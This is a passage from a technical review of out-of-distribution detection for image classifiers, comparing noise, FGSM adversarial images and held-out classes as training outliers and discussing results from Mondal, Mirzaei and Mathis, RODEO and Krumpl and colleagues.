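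FGSM images have a higher average than noise for every detector, but they are the best source most of the time only for ASH. The averages also hide large differences between test sets. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class version of ImageNet, and ImageNet-1K is the usual 1,000-class version, here with a ResNet-50 network:

| Detector | Training data | OOD data | Noise | FGSM images | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
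| VRA | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 71.82% | 85.68% | 86.22% |
| PLF | CIFAR-100 | MNIST | 51.75% | 76.61% | 78.71% |
| ASH | ImageNet-200 | NINCO | 81.46% | 85.40% | 84.51% |
| PLF | ImageNet-200 | Textures | 85.38% | 78.23% | 88.70% |
| VRA | ImageNet-1K | Textures | 96.03% | 86.00% | 92.82% |
| VRA | ImageNet-1K | SSB-Hard | 64.44% | 72.61% | 70.74% |

On ImageNet-200, FGSM images gave the best results on all five test sets with ASH, not just on NINCO, but the worst results on three of the five with PLF.

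The last two rows come from the same network and detector. Tuning on noise gave excellent results on textures, which are far-OOD, and poor results on SSB-Hard, which is near-OOD. Tuning on FGSM images had the opposite effect. Across all the ImageNet results, FGSM images beat noise in 18 of 30 near-OOD comparisons but only 19 of 45 far-OOD ones. The difference is modest, but we would expect it if outliers close to the data mainly help with near-OOD inputs.

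Mondal and colleagues slightly overstate their results for held-out classes. They write that PLF did best with held-out classes on all five test sets for ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50, but their table shows this on only three. Noise did better on Textures and OpenImage-O.

Real outliers can still do better than any of these. On CIFAR-10, PLF's average near-OOD AUROC was 83.7% with noise, 85.9% with FGSM images and 86.8% with held-out classes. It was 89.7% with OpenOOD's own tuning set, which consists of TinyImageNet photographs. The comparison isn't quite fair, because one of the two near-OOD test sets also comes from TinyImageNet.

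### Two weaknesses in the comparison

Unlike the noise images, FGSM images start from real photographs and have perturbations that follow a gradient. The comparison lacks a control that adds random noise of the same size as these perturbations to photographs, so the advantage of FGSM images over noise images may come entirely from the photographs.

The other weakness is how the noise level, ε and the number of held-out classes are chosen. For each, Mondal and colleagues chose the value at which the tuned detector best separated new outliers of the same kind from familiar images. This avoids looking at the test sets, but it tends to favour easy outliers. An ε of 0.1 is likely to be chosen over 0.005 because the change to the image is twenty times larger.

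Results for different numbers of held-out classes suggest that this number affects the comparison. On ImageNet-200, the selection rule gave ten held-out classes for ASH, KNN and PLF. Using thirty would have raised the average AUROC of each by about 0.9 percentage points. The FGSM images would then have been best for ASH on three test sets instead of five, and for KNN on none instead of four. Nobody could have known this without the test results, and a different ε might have helped the FGSM images just as much. Still, the ranking on ImageNet-200 is fragile, including the FGSM images' best result on all five test sets for ASH.

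### Why more parameters can make it worse

FGSM images did about as well as held-out classes for ASH and KNN, but 0.8 points worse for ReAct, 1.2 worse for VRA and 2.8 worse for PLF. Mondal and colleagues suggest that detectors with more parameters may overfit to noise or adversarial perturbations.

Suppose a network computes two numbers for each image, one for how clearly the image shows a known object and one for how much faint, fine-grained texture it contains.

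| Image | Object | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 4 to 6 | 1 |
| FGSM copies of them | 4 to 6 | 3 |
| Horse | 2 | 1 |

One detector scores each image by *object − texture*, and only its threshold can be tuned. The cats and dogs score between 3 and 5, their FGSM copies between 1 and 3, and the horse 1. A threshold near 3 separates the cats and dogs from nearly all the copies and also rejects the horse.

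A more flexible detector can weight each number differently. Tuning it on the FGSM copies will drive the weight on *object* to zero, because texture alone separates the copies perfectly and the object number only adds noise. The horse has the same texture value as the cats and dogs, so the detector now accepts it.

With held-out classes as outliers, the flexible detector would have learned to use the object number. Its flexibility is harmful only when the training outliers differ from the data in a way that real unfamiliar inputs don't.

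The averages fit this explanation but are weak evidence for it, because there are only five detectors and they differ in much more than their number of parameters. PLF also did nearly as well on CIFAR-100 with FGSM images (80.1%) as with held-out classes (80.9%), so a detector with seven parameters doesn't always overfit. A direct test would check whether PLF separates new FGSM images much better than the simpler detectors do while separating real OOD inputs worse.

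### How near outliers should be

*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) uses a one-dimensional example to explain why outliers should be close to the data. In a version with numbers filled in, familiar inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 9 and unfamiliar ones from 11 to 21. The detector accepts everything below a threshold, and an attacker can move any input by up to 1.

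Only a threshold of 10 is safe. An attacker can push a familiar input from 9 up to 10, or an unfamiliar one from 11 down to 10, but no further. Training has to find this threshold without the unfamiliar inputs, using artificial outliers that start at some point above the data. If training includes attacks on both the data and the outliers, these are the thresholds that make no training errors, and the share of unfamiliar inputs that the highest of them accepts:

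| Outliers start at | Thresholds without training errors | Accepted, no attack | Accepted, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 13 | 10 to 12 | 10% | 20% |
| 15 | 10 to 14 | 30% | 40% |

Outliers at 11 force the detector to put its threshold in the right place. With more distant outliers, any threshold within a range separates the training data perfectly, and the detector may learn a bad one.

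Mirzaei and Mathis make this argument for attacked inputs. Without attacks, any threshold from 9 to 11 would make no errors on the test, so distant outliers are less of a problem, but they still don't determine which threshold to use. If the outliers start at 15 and the threshold is set halfway between them and the data, at 12, the detector accepts a tenth of the unfamiliar inputs even without an attack.

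Adversarial copies of the familiar inputs would be bad outliers here. An attack can move a familiar input to 10 at most, and this detector should accept everything up to that point. Most copies would land among the data; for example, 5 might become 6. If there were many off-manifold directions, most copies would miss the data, but a detector meant to tolerate small changes should still accept them. The example therefore supports using outliers just beyond the range of an attack.

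#### Near and too near in practice

Mirzaei and Mathis's own detector, AROS, makes its outliers in feature space. They fit a bell curve to the features of each class and draw artificial features from its tails. When they used random features unrelated to the data instead, with CIFAR-10 as training data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, the AUROC fell from 88.2% to 85.3% on clean images and from 80.1% to 76.5% under a strong attack. The outliers from the tails, which are nearer to the data, did better on all six pairs of datasets, by 2 to 7 points on clean images.

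Detection gets worse when the artificial outliers are too close to the training data. A parameter β controls how unusual an artificial feature must be. At β = 0.1 it must be less typical than about 90% of the training features, and at β = 0.5 less typical than only half. On the same two datasets, the clean AUROC fell from 86.6% at β = 0.1 to 79.4% at 0.25 and 65.4% at 0.5. At β = 0.5, many of the artificial outliers are ordinary features, so the detector learns to reject real data.

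### The direction also matters

*RODEO* argues that outliers for robust detectors should be near the data, diverse, and different from it in meaning. Its theorem on nearness includes an angle that matters as much as the distance.

The familiar inputs form a bell-shaped cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The unfamiliar inputs form another such cloud with its centre at distance D, and the training outliers form a third at distance D′. The angle between the directions to these two centres is θ. The best detector for this training data has a flat boundary halfway between the familiar inputs and the training outliers. If an attacker can move any input by ε, the error rates are

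familiar inputs rejected = 1 − Φ(D′/2 − ε)
unfamiliar inputs accepted = 1 − Φ(D cos θ − D′/2 − ε)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. With D = 4 and ε = 0.5, this gives:

| Training outliers | Familiar inputs rejected | Unfamiliar inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Distance 2, right direction | 30.9% | 0.6% |
| Distance 4, right direction | 6.7% | 6.7% |
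| Distance 8, right direction | 0.02% | 69.1% |
| Distance 4, 60° off | 6.7% | 69.1% |
| Distance 4, 90° off | 6.7% | 99.4% |

According to the theorem, when attacks are small, the total error grows as outliers move farther out, provided they are at least as far away as the unfamiliar inputs. The second and third rows illustrate this. In the fourth row, outliers at exactly the right distance but 60° off in direction do just as badly at catching unfamiliar inputs.

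The last row is the worrying one for adversarial inputs, because the perturbations on FONTS were almost perpendicular to the manifold, while unseen classes depart from the data along the manifold. But a neural network's boundary may not be flat, so the 99.4% figure shouldn't be taken literally.

#### Covering every direction

A second theorem in *RODEO* supports using diverse training outliers. Suppose all the clouds are tiny and the unfamiliar inputs can appear in any direction, at a fixed distance from the data. If all the training outliers are in one place, the boundary is a flat surface on that side of the data. When the unfamiliar inputs are on the opposite side, the detector accepts all of them, so its error rate on an equal mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs is 50%, no better than guessing. If the training outliers instead cover the whole sphere at that distance, the best boundary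 is a sphere around the data with half the radius, and the error is zero.

This is a clear argument for diversity, but it doesn't give a practical method, because covering a sphere evenly in thousands of dimensions takes an enormous number of points. Real detectors must therefore rely on unfamiliar inputs appearing in only some directions.

#### Experiments with real images

*RODEO* also reports an experiment on ALOE and ATD, two detectors trained on perturbed outliers. Replacing their TinyImageNet outliers with house numbers, handwritten digits or noise made them notably worse at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, especially under attack. The paper attributes this to the replacements being farther from the in-distribution data. But digits are also far less varied than the photographs in TinyImageNet, so the experiment can't separate the effect of distance from that of diversity.

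*RODEO* is designed to satisfy all three criteria. It looks up words close to a class name, such as "nail" for "screw", and removes those that are too similar. It also adds phrases like "broken screw" to get outliers that differ in appearance. A diffusion model guided by CLIP then gradually changes a real training image to match the new word or phrase. A final filter removes any image that is still too close to the original class according to CLIP.

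When Mirzaei and Mathis retested these methods on 15 pairs of datasets, the benefit appeared only under attack:

| Method | Mean AUROC, clean | Mean AUROC, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| ALOE | 81.4% | 25.5% |
| ATD | 81.6% | 37.4% |
| RODEO | 82.1% | 44.4% |

The attack in this comparison altered both familiar and unfamiliar images, with larger changes than ALOE trained on. RODEO also used a different kind of network, so its outliers may not explain all of its advantage. On clean images, choosing outliers more carefully gained less than one point.

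### Adversarial inputs against the three criteria

Adversarial copies of training images are near the data in pixel distance. Unlike noise, they keep the lighting, background and style of the originals. They may even be too near, as in the threshold example. Pixel distance also isn't quite the right measure for recognising unseen classes, because a photograph of a horse can be close to one of a dog in what it shows while differing from it in nearly every pixel.

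A large training set provides thousands of starting images, so adversarial copies surround the data in many places. The changes vary much less, because they all follow one network's gradient. Grosse and colleagues' detector, trained on FGSM examples, missed most digits from a different attack, which suggests that varied starting images don't make up for uniform changes.

Adversarial copies fail the test of differing in meaning from the training data almost by definition, since an attack is supposed to leave the content unchanged. Held-out classes pass this test and resemble the training data in most other ways, because they come from the same collection. This is probably the main reason they did well in Mondal and colleagues' comparison. Noise also differs in meaning, but it is too far from the training data.

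Holding out more classes does not consistently improve PLF's average AUROC. On ImageNet-200, going from 10 to 40 held-out classes raised it from 87.1% to 87.9%, but on ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50, going from 50 to 300 lowered it from 87.3% to 85.1%. Holding out more classes adds diversity, but it also leaves a network less similar to the original, which may cancel the benefit.

Perturbed training images have these failings, but other kinds of adversarial search can produce outliers that differ in meaning from the in-distribution data. ALOE perturbs photographs that already show something else, and BOOD pushes features far enough to change the content.

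### What adversarial training does to OOD detection

Ordinary adversarial training keeps the original labels on perturbed images, so the network learns to treat the space just around the data as familiar. Using perturbed images as outliers teaches it the opposite. If ordinary adversarial training improved the detection of unfamiliar inputs, it would be an easy way to benefit from adversarial examples.

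In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) found no such benefit. They compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in different ways, testing each with 21 detectors on eight OOD datasets. Fourteen of the networks were trained on perturbations of various sizes, and a fifteenth was trained the same way with the perturbation size set to zero.

The network trained without perturbations had an average AUROC of 88.9%, and none of the other fourteen networks did better. Very small perturbations made almost no difference to the average, which was also 88.9% at a Euclidean length of 0.05. It fell to 86.0% at a length of 1 and 79.9% at a length of 3, and was about 71% at the strongest per-pixel setting. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs also fell, from 75.9% with no perturbation to 62.9% at a length of 3.

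The loss of accuracy could explain part of the decline, because confidence-based detectors tend to mistake misclassified familiar images for unfamiliar ones. But when Krumpl and colleagues counted only the familiar images that each network classified correctly, AUROC still rose and fell with accuracy. They also note that adversarial training compresses the gaps between class scores, which leaves confidence-based detectors less of a difference to use. These detectors were more affected than KNN and other distance-based ones.

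None of these tests included attacks, against which adversarial training helps. Mirzaei and Mathis compared an ordinary CIFAR classifier with an adversarially trained one, using three simple detectors on four pairs of datasets. Adversarial training lowered the AUROC on clean data in ten of the twelve cases. Under attack, it raised the AUROC in all twelve, but never above 28%, far below the 50% expected by chance.

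Adversarial training was more useful as a first stage for AROS, which then also trained on artificial outliers. With CIFAR-10 as training data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, starting from an adversarially trained network instead of an ordinary one raised the AUROC under attack from 56.7% to 80.1% and lowered the clean AUROC from 90.1% to 88.2%.
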